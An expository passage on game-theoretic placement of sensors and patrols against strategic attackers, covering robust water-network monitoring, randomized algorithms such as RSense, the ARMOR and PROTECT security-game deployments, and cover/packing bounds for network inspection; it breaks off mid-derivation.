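SATURATE guarantees a worst-case score at least as high as that of the best placement of *b* sensors, but it may use up to α*b* sensors. If each attack is simply detected or missed, α is 1 plus the natural logarithm of the largest number of attacks that one sensor can detect. For a sensor that monitors 100 components, α is about 5.6, so matching the best placement of five sensors could take as many as 28. Buying that many would be expensive for a utility, but this is an upper limit and the actual number can be far smaller. Krause,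 McMahan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can offer a better guarantee under standard assumptions about computational difficulty.

*Robust Sensor Placement for Detecting Adversarial Contaminations in Water Distribution Systems* (2009) applies robust placement to a hypothetical system of more than 12,000 nodes. The method accounts for sensor failures and can produce placements that perform well against both malicious and accidental contamination.

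### Randomizing the placement

SATURATE assumes that the attacker chooses after seeing the sensors. If the attacker cannot see where the sensors are on a given day, the operator can do better by randomizing their placement. In the hospital example, the operator should monitor the main with probability 5/6 and the streets with probability 1/6. The expected loss from any attack is then at most 1/6, compared with 0.2 for the best fixed placement.

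Krause, Roper and Golovin introduced the RSense algorithm for this problem in *Randomized Sensing in Adversarial Environments* (2011). They had in mind operators who manage a network of installed sensors or coordinate mobile ones, such as drones. Sensors are easier to move in these settings than in a water system with permanent monitoring stations.

Randomizing also makes the computation easier, even though there are many more randomized placements than fixed ones. If the operator knows how likely each attack is, the best response is the placement with the highest average score, and the greedy algorithm finds a placement with at least 63% of that score. RSense therefore turns the worst-case problem into a long series of average-case problems.

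It does this with the multiplicative weights algorithm, which gives each attack a weight, separate from the criticality weight of the component. All the attack weights start at 1. In each round, the algorithm treats them as relative probabilities and uses the greedy method to find a good placement against that mixture of attacks. It then raises the weight of each attack that would have succeeded against the placement, by a factor that grows with the loss. After many rounds, the operator picks one round uniformly at random and uses its placement.

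The pump and valve from the first section illustrate the process. The pump has criticality weight 1, the valve has 0.5, and there is one sensor. Here, a loss of 1 doubles the attack weight, and a loss of 0.5 multiplies it by the square root of 2, about 1.41.

| Round | Attack weight of pump | Attack weight of valve | Sensor location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Pump |
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | Pump |
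| 3 | 1 | 2 | Valve |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Pump |

In round 3 the two locations are equally good, and the table shows the case where the algorithm breaks the tie in favor of the valve. By round 4 the attack weights are equal again and the cycle restarts. The sensor spends two rounds in three at the pump and one at the valve, which is exactly the equilibrium placement.

Larger networks rarely work out so neatly, but there is a general guarantee. Let *V*\* be the highest expected score that any randomized placement can ensure against every attack. The algorithm's placement ensures at least

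(1 − 1/e) *V*\* − ε,

where ε is an error that the operator can make as small as desired by running more rounds. In every round, some placement scores at least *V*\* against the current mixture of attacks, because the best randomized placement does so on average. The greedy placement scores at least 63% of that. The changing attack weights also ensure that, over the whole run, no single attack does better against the chosen placements than the mixtures did by more than ε per round. The guarantee for the mixtures therefore carries over, less ε, to each individual attack.

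Bahamondes and Dahan, who later adapted the algorithm to several simultaneous attacks, give a bound on the number of rounds it needs. For a single attack on one of *m* components, 4 ln(*m*)/ε² rounds are enough, where ε is the error. With 1,000 components and an error of 0.05, that is about 11,000 rounds, each with one greedy calculation. Doubling the number of components adds about 1,100 rounds, while halving the error quadruples the number of rounds. The method requires a list of attacks short enough to update in every round.

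Krause, Roper and Golovin evaluated RSense on two real-world sensing problems. Its guarantee of 63% of the best achievable detection rate is weaker than it may look to an operator who cares about losses. If the best randomized placement detects 95% of attacks, the guarantee only ensures that RSense detects about 60%, so the share of undetected attacks could rise from 5% to 40%. Bahamondes and Dahan point out that when the aim is to minimize undetected attacks, the mathematical structure of the problem rules out a fixed factor of this kind, and the quality of the approximation depends on the network.

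RSense can handle components of unequal criticality because each attack can have its own score between 0 and 1. But the algorithm only computes a placement from those scores. It does not show how the scores affect the placement in general, such as which components an operator can safely leave unmonitored. Milošević and colleagues later observed that researchers had not considered how differences in criticality affect monitoring decisions, for either fixed or randomized sensor placement.

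## Randomized patrols for targets of unequal value, 2007 to 2015

While engineers were working on sensors for water networks, computer scientists at the University of Southern California were randomizing police patrols. Their models, called security games, have targets of unequal value and too few patrols to guard them all, and they give a general rule for which targets to leave unguarded. The operator is a police force or coast guard, the components are targets, and the sensors are patrols. In most of these games a patrol protects only the target where it stands, so a target's coverage probability is the chance that a patrol is there.

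### Four payoffs for each target

In a security game, each target has four payoffs, one for the attacker and one for the defender if a patrol is there during an attack, and one for each if not. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) use this example in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*.

| | Patrol at the target | No patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's payoff | 5 | −20 |
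| Attacker's payoff | −10 | 30 |

If the target is covered with probability *c*, an attacker who loses 10 when caught and gains 30 otherwise has an expected payoff of −10*c* + 30(1 − *c*) = 30 − 40*c*. This falls to zero at *c* = 3/4, when one attack in four would still succeed. In the basic sensor game, the attacker loses nothing when detected, so the expected payoff reaches zero only if detection is certain.

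The payoffs do not have to add up to zero. A terrorist whom the police catch may still value the publicity, for example.

The operator moves first by committing to coverage probabilities. The attacker learns these by watching the patrols over time, but does not know where the patrols will be on the day of the attack. Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) uses a small example to show how moving first can help. In each cell of the payoff table, the leader's payoff comes first.

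| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the players choose simultaneously, the leader plays A, which gives the leader 1 more than B whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to tossing a fair coin between A and B, D becomes the better reply and the leader gets 3.5 on average. Playing A two thirds of the time would raise the average to about 3.67 if the follower still chose D, but C and D would then be equally good for the follower.

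The usual theory assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favor. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2019) write in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that the standard justification is that the leader can often remove the tie with a tiny adjustment. This fails if one patrol always guards two targets together and the attacker's payoffs are the same at both, because no change to the schedule will make one more attractive than the other.

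### Checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to decide which approach roads should have vehicle checkpoints, and in November to assign bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals. Before ARMOR, they had alternated the checkpoints from one day to the next, a pattern that an observer could easily learn.

ARMOR also allows for several types of attacker, such as smugglers and terrorists, each with its own payoffs and probability of appearing. In the largest game, the police had 784 ways to assign the dogs, and each type of attacker could strike one of seven terminals or do nothing. The police wanted to model four types. ARMOR's solver solved the game with all four within 80 seconds, while an older method could not solve it with more than two in the 20 minutes allowed.

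The officers could override the schedule, for instance when they had intelligence about a particular road. The program warned them if they forced a combination it would rarely generate, since frequent overrides would undo the randomization. The officers disliked an early version that planned the dog patrols in great detail and preferred a looser schedule.

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with a schedule that gave every terminal the same chance of getting a dog team. On one Friday, three teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams on the equal-chance schedule scored −1.47. If the model is right, this is good evidence that the weighting matters, but the scores are based on the model's own payoffs and prediction of the attacker's behavior.

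The field evidence is more limited. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment. Checkpoints on the old schedule might have led to the same arrests. The trade article *Police behaving predictably* reports that officials judged the six-month checkpoint trial a success in February 2008 and began using the program routinely.

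### Adding targets in order of the attacker's gain

ARMOR's solver worked from a list of every possible assignment. This was feasible for 784 assignments, but there are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to assign ten patrols to 100 targets. Kiekintveld and colleagues avoided the list by calculating only the coverage probability of each target. Their fastest algorithm, ORIGAMI, assumes that a patrol at the attacked target always helps the operator and hurts the attacker.

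Suppose there is one patrol and four targets, A, B, C and D. Attacking them is worth 20, 15, 12 and 8 to the attacker if the patrol is elsewhere, and 0 if it is there. ORIGAMI starts with the most attractive target and covers it just enough to make it no better than the next one. It then increases the coverage of both until they are no better than the third, and so on.

| Targets covered | Attacker's expected gain at each | Total coverage needed |
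|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 12 | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 |
| A, B and C | 8 | 0.60 + 0.47 + 0.33 = 1.40 |

The last row needs more than one patrol, so the algorithm stops after the second row and has 0.40 of a patrol left. It divides this among A, B and C so that they stay equally attractive. The final coverage probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and an attack on any of the three is worth 10. Target D gets no coverage, because even an unopposed attack there is worth only 8.

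In general, let *u* be the attacker's payoff at a target without a patrol and *g* the payoff with one. To reduce the attacker's expected payoff there to *x*, the operator needs a coverage probability of

*c* = (*u* − *x*)/(*u* − *g*).

ORIGAMI also stops when a target reaches a coverage probability of 1. For example, if attackers gained 12 from striking A even when caught, no number of patrols could reduce their best payoff below 12.

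The calculation does not use the operator's own payoffs. By Dresher's "no soft spot" principle, the operator should not cover D, and shifting some coverage from A to B would lead the attacker to choose A. The operator therefore does best by minimizing the attacker's highest payoff, however the operator ranks the targets.

With several patrols, the police still have to turn the probabilities into daily assignments. One way is to lay the probabilities end to end as segments of a line, whose total length is the number of patrols. The police mark a random point in the first unit of the line and another point every unit after it. They send a patrol to each target whose segment contains a mark. No segment is longer than one unit, so no target gets two patrols, and each target's chance of a patrol equals the length of its segment.

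ARMOR's solver ran out of memory on randomly generated games with more than about 20 targets and five patrols. ORIGAMI solved games with 3,000 targets and 25 patrols in seconds, and in a single trial it solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 patrols in an hour and a half.

### Targets that need no monitoring

Research on computer networks produced the same rule. *A Game Theoretical Framework on Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks* (Chen and Leneutre, 2009) models a defender who divides monitoring time among machines of different value, and an attacker who chooses a machine without seeing the defender's plan. The attacker gains the machine's value if the attack goes undetected and loses the same amount if it is detected. The model also includes false alarms, imperfect detection, and the costs of attacking and monitoring.

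Chen and Leneutre sort the machines by value and find a cutoff. They call the machines above it the "sensible target set" and prove that a rational attacker has no reason to strike any machine below the cutoff, whatever the defender does. In the four-target example, A, B and C have coverage probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. These add up to 1, the whole patrol, so any other schedule gives at least one of the three no more coverage than it has here. An attack on that target is worth at least 10, so D, at 8, is never the best choice.

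The defender should therefore monitor only machines above the cutoff, and should divide the time so that an attack on any of them has the same expected payoff. Chen and Leneutre tested a model of a military network with ten machines, good detectors and low costs, and both players concentrated on the six most valuable machines. In a second test, based on an airport's wireless network with weaker detectors and higher costs, they concentrated on only four. A weak detector does little to deter an attack on a valuable machine, so the defender runs out of monitoring time sooner.

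With more detectors, the differences in value can stop mattering. In the military example, six detectors could monitor each of the ten machines about 56% of the time, which would be enough to make attacking any of them unprofitable. The percentage is the same for every machine because the attacker's gain and loss both grow in proportion to the machine's value. If attackers lost nothing when detected, and detection only prevented the damage, as in the basic sensor game, a more valuable target would always need more coverage to be equally unattractive.

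### Committing first or moving simultaneously

ARMOR assumes that the attacker has studied the patrols, while Chen and Leneutre's main model assumes that the attacker has not. An operator often cannot tell which is true. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) examines when this uncertainty matters.

In a zero-sum game, the best placement is the same either way. For an example that is not zero-sum, suppose one patrol can guard either a monument or a power station. Attacking the monument would bring the attacker more publicity, but losing the power station would do more harm. Both players' payoffs are 0 if the patrol is at the attacked target.

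| | Attacker's gain if no patrol is there | Operator's loss if no patrol is there |
|---|---|---|
| Monument | 2 | 1 |
| Power station | 1 | 4 |

If the players move simultaneously, the operator has to make the two targets equally attractive to the attacker, who will otherwise strike the better one. The operator does this by covering the monument with probability 2/3 and the power station with probability 1/3, the same probabilities as for the pump and the valve. The attacker strikes the monument with probability 4/5 and the power station with probability 1/5, so that the operator has no reason to move the patrol. The operator's expected loss is 0.8.

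The best placement for an operator who commits first is also 2/3 at the monument and 1/3 at the power station. The attacker would still choose the monument if it had less coverage, and would succeed more often, but would switch to the power station if the monument had more. At 2/3 and 1/3 the attacker is indifferent between the targets, so the operator can draw the attacker to the monument by reducing coverage there very slightly. The expected loss is then about 1/3, so committing first improves the operator's result with essentially the same placement.

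Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in any game where the attacker strikes one target and a patrol that can guard a group of targets can also guard any part of the group, every best placement for an operator who commits first is also an equilibrium placement when the players move simultaneously.

When each patrol covers a fixed set of targets, the operator's best strategy can depend on whether it commits first or moves at the same time as the attacker. In one counterexample, a single patrol can guard either two attractive targets or two others that no attacker wants. Guarding the attractive pair lowers the attacker's payoff from 5 to 2 at the first target and from 4 to 3 at the second. The operator strongly prefers to avoid an attack on the second, but that is where the attacker strikes if the patrol always guards this pair. An operator who commits first does better by sending the patrol to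 the unwanted targets half the time, which makes the two attractive targets equally appealing, so the attacker is willing to strike the first. With simultaneous moves, the operator cannot influence the attacker's choice this way, so the patrol should always guard the attractive pair.

Sensors are bundles too, since a sensor cannot monitor only part of its monitoring set. The result still covers the sensor game because that game is zero-sum, but it might fail if the two players valued components differently. However, when Korzhyk and colleagues tested random games with bundles and a single attack, the committed placement was also an equilibrium placement in more than 94% of games. The two placements differed much more often when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once.

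Games that are not zero-sum also require the operator to know what the attacker wants. In the monument example, if the attacker actually preferred the power station, the operator's expected loss would be 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7. Guarding the power station four days out of five would limit the expected loss to 0.8 against any attacker.

### Patrols that protect neighboring targets

An officer at one gate can often see the next gate, and a camera may cover several doors. In *Security Games with Protection Externalities*, Gan, An and Vorobeychik (2015) study games in which a patrol at one target also protects its neighbors. This brings security games much closer to sensor placement and makes them NP-hard to solve. As with fixed sensors, the proof relies on set cover, because an operator can be sure of stopping every attack only with enough patrols to protect every target at once.

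ORIGAMI fails here because it assumes the operator can divide coverage freely. When each patrol protects one target, any coverage probabilities are possible as long as none exceeds 1 and they add up to no more than the number of patrols. When a patrol also protects neighboring targets, this is no longer true, and the operator again has to consider whole sets of locations.

Gan and colleagues' algorithm, CLASPE, starts with a few sets of locations and finds the best way to randomize among them. It then searches for another set that would improve the result, adds it and repeats. It tries a greedy method first and uses a slower exact method only when the greedy one finds nothing, so the final answer is still optimal. CLASPE solved randomly generated games with 200 targets in under 100 seconds. Handling 200 targets is useful for a large building or a small water network, but ORIGAMI could handle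 a million.

A schedule that ignores neighboring targets is faster to compute, but in Gan and colleagues' tests it left the operator noticeably worse off, even when each patrol protected few additional targets.

### Attackers who make mistakes

All these calculations assume that the attacker finds the exact best response, which people often fail to do. In 2011, Rong Yang and colleagues tested patrol schedules against volunteers who played the attacker. Schedules based on the quantal response model did better than those that assumed a perfect best response.

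Under quantal response, an attacker is more likely to choose a better target but sometimes chooses a worse one. If a target's expected payoff to the attacker is *u*, the probability of an attack on it is proportional to

e^(λ*u*),

where λ measures how precisely the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 the attacker picks targets at random, and as λ grows the behavior approaches a perfect best response. In the four-target example, with λ = 0.5, the attacker would strike the unguarded target D about 11% of the time.

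In a zero-sum game, such mistakes cannot hurt an operator who uses the equilibrium placement, but in other games they can greatly increase the operator's loss. With coverage of 2/3 at the monument and 1/3 at the power station, the two targets are equally attractive, so a quantal-response attacker strikes each half the time for any value of λ. The operator's expected loss is 1.5, rather than the 1/3 that the theory of commitment predicts.

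The US Coast Guard's patrol scheduler, PROTECT, began scheduling boat patrols in the Port of Boston in April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) describe it in *PROTECT* as the first deployed system to use quantal response. Risk analysts assigned payoffs to the port's targets based on possible deaths, injuries and economic damage. The designers first tried to plan routes from target to target, but this required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and they thought it would micromanage the boat crews. They therefore grouped nearby targets into patrol areas. The schedule lists which areas a crew should visit and what to do in each. Longer activities are more likely to stop an attack.

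PROTECT's designers made the game zero-sum as a first step, so they did not have to estimate the attacker's payoffs separately. In a zero-sum game, quantal response can exploit an attacker's likely mistakes, but a placement designed for an imprecise attacker generally gives a weaker guarantee against a precise one. In simulations with errors in the payoffs, in the attacker's observations and in the execution of patrols, An and colleagues found that PROTECT was much more robust than a schedule that assumed a perfectly rational attacker.

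PROTECT's field evaluation went further than ARMOR's. An and colleagues compared PROTECT's schedules with human-made ones, and a team of mock attackers assessed the patrols before and after the system was introduced. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) reports that the Coast Guard called the Boston deployment a success. New York adopted the system in early 2012, and Los Angeles and Long Beach followed, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

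Mock attackers can judge whether patrols look predictable, but not whether the patrols have deterred a real attack, and terrorist attacks on US ports are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. Boston was also a favorable place to start. Defense Media Network reports that the project team considered every US port and chose Boston partly because its geography was relatively simple.

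## Monitoring a network whose components all count equally, 2016 to 2022

Most security games allowed for a single attack and gave each patrol one target to protect. Sensors that have overlapping monitoring sets and face several simultaneous attacks need a different analysis, which began with *Network sensing for security against link disruption attacks* (Dahan, Sela Perelman and Amin, 2016). The full version, *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, came out as a preprint in 2017 and in the journal *Operations Research* in 2022. Its one large simplification is that every component has weight 1.

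The operator places up to *b* sensors and the attacker strikes up to *a* components, both without seeing the other's choice. The operator's payoff is the number of attacks that the sensors detect, and the attacker's payoff is the number that they miss. These payoffs add up to the total number of attacks, which the operator cannot influence, so detecting as many as possible is the same as missing as few as possible. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game in which the operator loses 1 for every undetected attack.

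Dahan and colleagues start by asking what is the smallest number of sensors that will detect a given share of attacks (the detection rate) on average, even if the attacker chooses the worst possible targets. A utility might ask the same question when it draws up a budget.

### Cycling over a cover and a packing

The answer uses a smallest set cover, of size *n*, and a largest set packing, of size *m*. The interesting case is a network large compared with both players' resources, with *b* < *n* and *a* < *m*.

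*Network interdiction and inspection models for cyber-physical security* (Amin, 2017) gives an example with eight junctions and ten links, in which a sensor monitors only the links that meet at its junction. Junctions 1, 3, 5 and 7 form a smallest cover. Links 1, 5, 6 and 10, no two of which share a junction, form a largest packing. Both have size 4. The operator has two sensors, and the attacker can strike two links.

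The operator tosses a coin to place the two sensors at junctions 1 and 3 or at junctions 5 and 7. Every link touches at least one of these four junctions, and each junction has a sensor half the time, so the operator detects an attack on any link with probability at least 1/2. The attacker also tosses a coin, and strikes links 1 and 5 or links 6 and 10. Two sensors can monitor at most two of these four links, wherever they are placed, and the attacker strikes each link half the time. The operator therefore detects at most one of the two attacks on average. Neither player can improve on a detection rate of 1/2.

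When *b* does not divide *n*, the operator can arrange the locations of the cover in a circle and place sensors at *b* consecutive locations, starting from one picked at random. Each location then holds a sensor with probability *b*/*n*. Every component can be monitored from at least one of these locations, so the operator detects each attack with probability at least *b*/*n*.

The attacker can cycle over the packing in the same way and strike each of its *m* components with probability *a*/*m*. One sensor can monitor at most one component of the packing, so *b* sensors detect at most *ba*/*m* attacks on average, out of *a*. At equilibrium, therefore,

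*b*/*n* ≤ detection rate ≤ *b*/*m*.

If *n* = *m*, the two bounds coincide and the cycling strategies are an exact equilibrium. Each additional sensor then raises the detection rate by the same amount, 1/*n*, until the operator has a full cover, because an attacker can always move to whatever the new sensor does not protect. In the average-case problem in the water competition, by contrast, additional sensors brought diminishing returns because the first ones went where they detected the most random events.

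If *n* is larger than *m*, the cycling strategies are only approximate. The operator's strategy guarantees a rate of *b*/*n*, and no strategy can guarantee more than *b*/*m*, so cycling guarantees at least a fraction *m*/*n* of the best achievable rate.

Cycling over a smallest cover can give a lower detection rate than the best strategy. Take two separate copies of the network with three components in which each location monitors a different pair. A smallest cover of the whole network has four locations and a largest packing has two components, so with one sensor the bounds are 1/4 and 1/2. The operator achieves the best detection rate, 1/3, by choosing among all six locations with equal probability, because two of the six monitor each component. Cycling over a cover uses only four of the locations and guarantees only 1/4. Dahan and colleagues reduce such losses by column generation, a method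 that starts from the cycling strategy and adds useful placements to it.

### How many sensors to buy

Given these bounds, the operator needs at least α*m* sensors to reach a target detection rate α, because no strategy can reach it with fewer. The operator never needs more than α*n*, because cycling that many sensors over a cover reaches the target. Both numbers are rounded up.

Dahan and colleagues work through a pipeline network with 23 nodes and 34 pipes, where *n* = 4 and *m* = 3. To reach a detection rate of 75%, the operator needs at least 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 sensors, so at least three, and 0.75 × 4 = 3 sensors are enough. The minimum is therefore exactly three, even though *n* and *m* differ. With two sensors, the detection rate could not exceed 2/3.

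If the cover consists of locations A, B, C and D, the operator uses the placements ABC, BCD, CDA and DAB, each a quarter of the time. Each location is empty in one of the four. There are 1,771 ways to put three sensors at 23 nodes, but the operator needs only these four, which makes the schedule easy for a crew to follow.

The bounds do not always determine how many sensors are needed. If the target were 60%, they would show that one sensor is too few and three are enough, but the operator would have to solve the game more precisely to find out whether two would be enough.

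A fourth sensor would give complete coverage of the pipeline network, and the sensors would no longer need to be moved, so an operator who can afford four does not need the game.

### Every component gets some monitoring

Dahan and colleagues proved that when all components have equal weight, the operator monitors every component with positive probability in every equilibrium, even when sensors are scarce. The airport police, by contrast, could ignore the least attractive target. Dahan and colleagues also proved that both players use their full resources, so the operator places every sensor and the attacker makes all *a* attacks.

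At equilibrium, the operator always monitors any component that the attacker is certain to strike. The *b* sensors together detect at most *ba*/*m* attacks on average, which is less than one per sensor because *a* is less than *m*. Every placement the operator uses must therefore include a sensor whose removal would lose less than one detection on average. If the placement left a component unmonitored that was certain to be attacked, moving that sensor to cover it would gain one detection and lose less than one, so the operator would do better by moving it.

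The operator must monitor every component at least some of the time. If it never monitored some component, an attack there would always succeed, so no other component would be a better target. If there were *a* or more such components, the attacker would strike only them and the detection rate would be zero, below the *b*/*n* that the operator can guarantee. If there were fewer than *a*, the attacker would strike all of them every time. But the operator always monitors components that the attacker is certain to strike, so it could not have left these unmonitored.

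A similar argument shows why the attacker uses every available attack. An attacker with an attack to spare would use it on any component that the operator sometimes leaves unmonitored. If the attacker leaves an attack unused, the operator must always be monitoring every component outside the current targets. The components that are sometimes unmonitored are then few enough for the attacker to strike all of them every time, so the operator should always monitor these as well. The operator would then have to monitor the whole network at once, which is impossible with fewer than *n* sensors.

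If adding a sensor to one of the operator's placements would not help, that placement already detects every attack the attacker ever makes. But any placement of fewer than *n* sensors leaves some component unmonitored, and an attacker who picked components at random would sometimes hit it.

### The number of attacks does not matter, up to a point

A utility is unlikely to know how many places an intruder can strike at once, but Dahan and colleagues found that it does not need to if the number is below *m*. The equilibrium detection rate is the same for any such number, and a placement that is optimal against one attack is also optimal against several.

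If a placement detects an attack on any single component with probability at least *r*, it detects at least a share *r* of any group of attacks on average, because the average number of detections is the sum of the detection probabilities of the attacked components. The harder part of the proof is showing that an attacker with more attacks cannot lower the rate.

At equilibrium in the game with one attack, the attacker strikes no component with probability above 1/*m*. The sensors detect the attack with probability at most *b*/*m*, so every placement includes a sensor whose removal would lower the chance of detection by at most 1/*m*. If the attacker struck some component with probability above 1/*m*, the operator would move such a sensor there whenever that component was unmonitored. The component would then always be monitored, and the attacker would have no reason to strike it.

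An attacker with *a* attacks can multiply each of these probabilities by *a*, and none will exceed *a*/*m*, which is less than 1. The method that used evenly spaced marks along a line to turn coverage probabilities into daily police patrols also turns the scaled probabilities into sets of *a* different targets. Any placement then misses *a* times as many attacks on average, but the total number of attacks is also *a* times as large, so the detection rate does not change.

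The result also reduces the size of the linear program the operator has to solve. In the pipeline network, an attacker can choose two of the 34 pipes in 561 ways, and the program for two attacks would need a constraint for each. The program for one attack needs only 34 constraints and gives a placement that is optimal in both games.

This result is more reassuring when *m* is large. In the pipeline, *m* is only 3, so the result covers only attackers who can strike one or two pipes. In a larger network, *m* can be in the dozens or hundreds, and few intruders could strike that many places at once. The result assumes that damage adds up, so that two undetected attacks are exactly twice as bad as one. If two mains feed the same hospital, losing both at once could be far worse than losing them on separate occasions.

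### Too many attacks, or unequal weights

A small network shows what happens when the attacker has more than *m* attacks. One location monitors ten pipes, another monitors an eleventh, and the operator has one sensor. Here *n* = *m* = 2. Against one attack, the operator should divide the sensor's time equally between the two locations, which gives a detection rate of 1/2.

Against three attacks, the sensor should stay with the ten pipes permanently, which leaves the eleventh unmonitored. The attacker then gets at most one attack through, on the eleventh pipe. If the sensor spent any time at the eleventh pipe, the attacker could strike that pipe and two of the ten, and more than one attack would succeed on average. The detection rate is 2/3 if the attacker makes all three attacks, but the attacker could drop one of the two on the ten pipes and lose nothing, since the sensor would detect it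 anyway. Only the result that the operator uses all its resources still holds, because its proof does not depend on the number of attacks.

Unequal weights can have the same effect even when attacks are few. Suppose an operator has two sensors for a network with two mains of weight 1 and a side pipe of weight 0.25, each with its own sensor location. The largest packing contains all three components, so two attacks are still fewer than *m*.

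| | One attack | Two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Placement probability at each main | 5/6 | 1 |
| Placement probability at the side pipe | 1/3 | 0 |
| Expected loss | 1/6 | 1/4 |

With two attacks, the best placement leaves the side pipe unmonitored, so the number of attacks affects where the operator should put the sensors. The attacker always strikes the side pipe but needs the second attack only half the time, because the threat of it keeps the sensors at the mains. The proofs fail because they treat all detections as equally valuable. An attack that always succeeds is no longer the attacker's best option if the target is worth little, and moving a sensor to a component that is certain to be attacked no longer helps the operator if it exposes a more critical one. The operator should still use every sensor, because any component with positive weight is worth monitoring.

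### Thirteen water networks

The practical value of the cycling strategies depends on how close *n* and *m* are in real systems. Dahan and colleagues computed both for 13 water networks. The networks' sizes suggest that they include the two from the 2006 competition and the Kentucky network with 420 nodes. The table gives six of the 13, with *n* and *m* from early results that Amin presented. The last column gives the number of sensors necessary and the number sufficient for a target of 75%, calculated from the formulas.

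| Network | Length of pipe | *m* | *n* | Largest possible loss of detection rate | Sensors for a 75% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller competition network | 38 km | 7 | 7 | 0% | 6 |
| Kentucky network | 97 km | 18 | 19 | 5.3% | 14 or 15 |
| Network 7 | 153 km | 28 | 30 | 6.7% | 21 to 23 |
| Network 10 | 247 km | 45 | 45 | 0% | 34 |
| Network 13 | 477 km | 50 | 52 | 3.8% | 38 or 39 |
| Larger competition network | 1,844 km | 352 | 361 | 2.5% | 264 to 271 |

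In six of the 13 networks, *n* equals *m*, so cycling is optimal. In the worst case, Network 7, it loses at most 6.7% of the best achievable rate. Dahan and colleagues report an average of 2.7% for this bound, although the figures for the individual networks average about 2.2%. The true losses may be smaller, because the bound compares cycling with a rate that may be unachievable.

Finding a smallest cover is NP-hard in general, but for the ten smallest networks, a computer found the cover and the packing in less than half a second each, and the slowest calculation took 69 seconds. An operator who can find only a good cover, of size *n*′, can still guarantee a rate of *b*/*n*′ by cycling over it.

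Dahan and colleagues conclude that a small number of detectors can protect a large network well. The number is small relative to the size of the network. In the larger competition network, 271 sensors would occupy about 2% of the nodes. But with 20 sensors, the number the competition allowed, the detection rate would be only 5.5% to 5.7%, even though the cycling strategy would be close to the best available.

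In that figure, a pipe in a cul-de-sac is worth as much to the attacker as a trunk main. A utility with 20 sensors would rather protect the trunk mains, but the cycling strategy cannot favor them. For networks whose components differ in criticality, Dahan and colleagues suggest grouping components of equal importance and treating each group separately, with its own cover and packing. The operator would still have to decide how many sensors each group gets, and a sensor placed for the trunk mains may also monitor pipes in other groups.

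## How unequal criticality changes the best placement, 2019

In a short paper for the 2019 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, Milošević and colleagues gave each component its own criticality weight instead of grouping components by importance. They found exact solutions to the game with a single attack in two cases. The first allows any number of sensors but requires that no two monitoring sets overlap, and the second allows overlapping sets but only one sensor.

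Monitoring sets do not overlap if, for example, each sensor monitors a separate branch of a network. Milošević and colleagues noted in 2023 that overlap can also be undesirable, because sensors may interfere with each other or waste energy.

### One component per location

Suppose a location monitors a pump of weight 1 and thirty pipes of weight 0.9, and no other location monitors any of them. A sensor there protects all 31 components, so the attacker's chance of escaping detection is the same for each, and the pump is the best target among them. The operator can therefore leave the pipes out of the calculation.

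The number of less critical components does not change the best placement. In the earlier example of a hospital main and ten side streets, the operator monitored the main with probability 5/6 and the streets with probability 1/6. These probabilities would be the same with one side street or a hundred. The number would matter if the operator were worried about accidents, since a hundred streets have more accidents than one, but an attacker with a single strike can hit only one street.

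### The threshold

Let *w*(*i*) be the weight of the most critical component at location *i*, and let ρ(*i*) be the probability that the location holds a sensor. The expected loss from an attack on that component is *w*(*i*)(1 − ρ(*i*)). To keep this at or below some level *V*, the operator needs

ρ(*i*) ≥ 1 − *V*/*w*(*i*).

If *w*(*i*) is less than *V*, the right-hand side is negative and the location needs no sensor, because even an attack that always succeeds there causes a loss of less than *V*.

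The placement probabilities of *b* sensors add up to at most *b*. The lowest loss that the operator can guarantee is therefore the *V* that uses up the whole budget:

Σ max(0, 1 − *V*/*w*(*i*)) = *b*,

where the sum runs over all locations. The left-hand side is 0 when *V* equals the largest weight, and it rises steadily to the number of locations as *V* falls to 0. Exactly one value of *V* therefore fits any budget too small to fill every location. The operator places a sensor at each location with probability max(0, 1 − *V*/*w*(*i*)). ORIGAMI, the patrol algorithm described earlier, gives the same probabilities for separate targets if the attacker gains nothing when detected.

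Only these probabilities hold the loss at *V*. Each is the minimum needed at its location, and together they use the whole budget, so extra sensor time at one location would raise the loss at another above *V*.

The operator still has to turn the probabilities into actual placements. Milošević and colleagues used Farkas' lemma, a standard result about when a set of linear inequalities has a solution, to prove that this is always possible. One practical method is to put evenly spaced marks along a line, as police schedulers did. Xu, Jiang and colleagues call it Comb Sampling in *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015). In their 2023 paper, Milošević and colleagues used an algorithm by Dziubiński and Roy that needs at most *n* + 1 different placements for *n* locations.

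Any mixture of placements with the right probabilities is equally good here. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) extends this to a game where the opponent hides several items among separate locations. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium of that game exactly when the inspection probability and the expected number of items at each location form an equilibrium of a much smaller game.

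### The attacker's side of the proof

The budget argument proves that the operator cannot guarantee a loss below *V*. The 2019 proof of the same result constructs an attacker strategy that forces a loss of at least *V*.

Let *p* be the number of locations whose weight is above *V*, and let *S* be the sum of 1/*w*(*i*) over those locations. The attacker strikes the most critical component at each of them with probability

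τ(*i*) = (1/*w*(*i*))/*S*,

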